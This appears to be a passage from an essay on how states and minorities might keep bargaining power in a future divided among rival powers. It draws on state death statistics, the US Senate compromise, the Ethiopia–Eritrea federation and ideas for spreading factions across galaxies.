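Many other states have lost their independence in systems that nobody unified. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 died, 50 of them violently. States between two rivals were especially at risk. Violent deaths became very rare after 1945, which Fazal credits largely to a norm against conquest. Some states later regained their independence, including Poland, which lost it again in 1939.

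A state can also shrink without a war. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. As long as each small piece of land adds only a little strength, the stronger state keeps asking for slightly more, and the weaker one keeps agreeing because fighting would be no better. So great powers could go a century without fighting each other while their smaller neighbours keep losing land.

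A system of rival states can outlast some of its members, which matters greatly to a minority whose values only one state represents. Suppose there are five powers, and each has an independent 70% chance of surviving the century. The chance that at least two survive is about 97%, but the chance that all five survive is only 17%, and the minority has a 70% chance of keeping its protector. If two states represent its values, the chance that at least one survives rises to 91%. The real risks wouldn't be independent, because a state that conquers one neighbour is better able to conquer the next.

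The values can outlive the state. Poles kept their language and religion for more than a century under foreign rule. But they lost their army, their treasury and a government that other countries had to deal with, and a group without these has little to offer in a bargain and no way to enforce one.

### Unions that kept their members and one that did not

States can also give up their independence by agreement and keep much of their bargaining power. In 1787 the American states had separate governments and only a weak common congress. Delaware had about 59,000 people and Virginia about 750,000, so the small states feared a national legislature based on population. Gunning Bedford, a Delaware delegate, warned that the small states might look for a foreign ally instead.

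The compromise gave every state two seats in the Senate, whatever its size. Under the constitution, no state can lose its equal vote there without its own consent. Delaware was the first state to ratify, and its convention did so unanimously. Delaware still has two senators, and Wyoming has as many as California, which has more than sixty times Wyoming's population.

The compromise behind the union was morally flawed, though. Nearly a fifth of the population was enslaved and had no part in the bargain, which gave the slave states extra seats in the House of Representatives. Eleven states tried to leave in 1860–61, but the small states' guarantee survived the war that followed, which killed more than 600,000 people.

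Eritrea had a guarantee too. It had been an Italian colony until British forces captured it in 1941, and in 1952 the United Nations joined it to Ethiopia in a federation. Eritrea was to keep its own parliament and flag and to run its domestic affairs. The Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, gradually took these powers away and annexed the territory in 1962. The United Nations did nothing to stop him. Eritreans had begun an armed revolt the year before, and it took them thirty years to win.

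In the American union, Virginia was the largest state but had only about a fifth of the people, so no state could rewrite the terms alone. In the federation of Ethiopia and Eritrea, Ethiopia had many times Eritrea's population and controlled the army, while the outside guarantor had no forces there and little interest. A union therefore seems to protect its members best when several of them are strong enough to restrain the largest.

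Moorhouse suggests that rival powers could gradually merge some of their functions, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency. Such a merger would be safer among five powers than between two, because if one of two partners pulls ahead, the union has no other member strong enough to hold it to the terms.

### Whether states are the right units

Governments sign treaties, but people in the same country disagree about religion, animals and what makes a life good. An agreement between the United States and China to split the galaxies evenly might give nothing to animal welfarists in either country. If one person in a million holds a view, only about 340 Americans hold it, and more people hold it abroad. Such a group has no state of its own, so it depends on several governments to let it own property and make bargains.

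Politics inside a country can also break an agreement between countries. Powell describes a country in which two factions compete for power, and winning a war would help the ruling faction stay in office. That faction may choose war even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. In this case, a steady balance between the country and its rival isn't enough to keep the peace.

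Tomasik suggests that every galaxy could contain all of the factions in proportion to their strength, instead of each faction having its own galaxies. The factions could then watch one another and settle most disputes locally, without waiting millions of years for messages from elsewhere. But one faction might destroy the others in some galaxies, and nobody far away could find out in time to help. Still, unlike the Polish state, which had all its territory in one place, a faction spread over many galaxies wouldn't lose everything if it were destroyed in one of them.

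Individuals and groups within a country have an advantage over states, because a court can enforce their contracts. But the most valuable resources don't belong to anyone yet, and Forethought points out that courts generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist. People might also sell their claims for too little. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold theirs for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. One safeguard would be to stop anyone from signing away more than, say, 10% of what they might eventually receive.

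None of this helps if a state stops tolerating minorities. MacAskill notes that a single country could use AGI to lock in a constitution within its own borders, even if it never dominated any other country. Its rulers might also design future citizens, most of whom could be AI systems, to agree with them.

But a minority can't do without states either. Courts rely on police, and treaties rely on armies, so somebody has to control the force that makes a bargain hold. If one government controls all of it, a minority that loses that government's protection has nowhere else to go. With several governments, its members may be able to take their property and move to another country, if their own government lets them leave.
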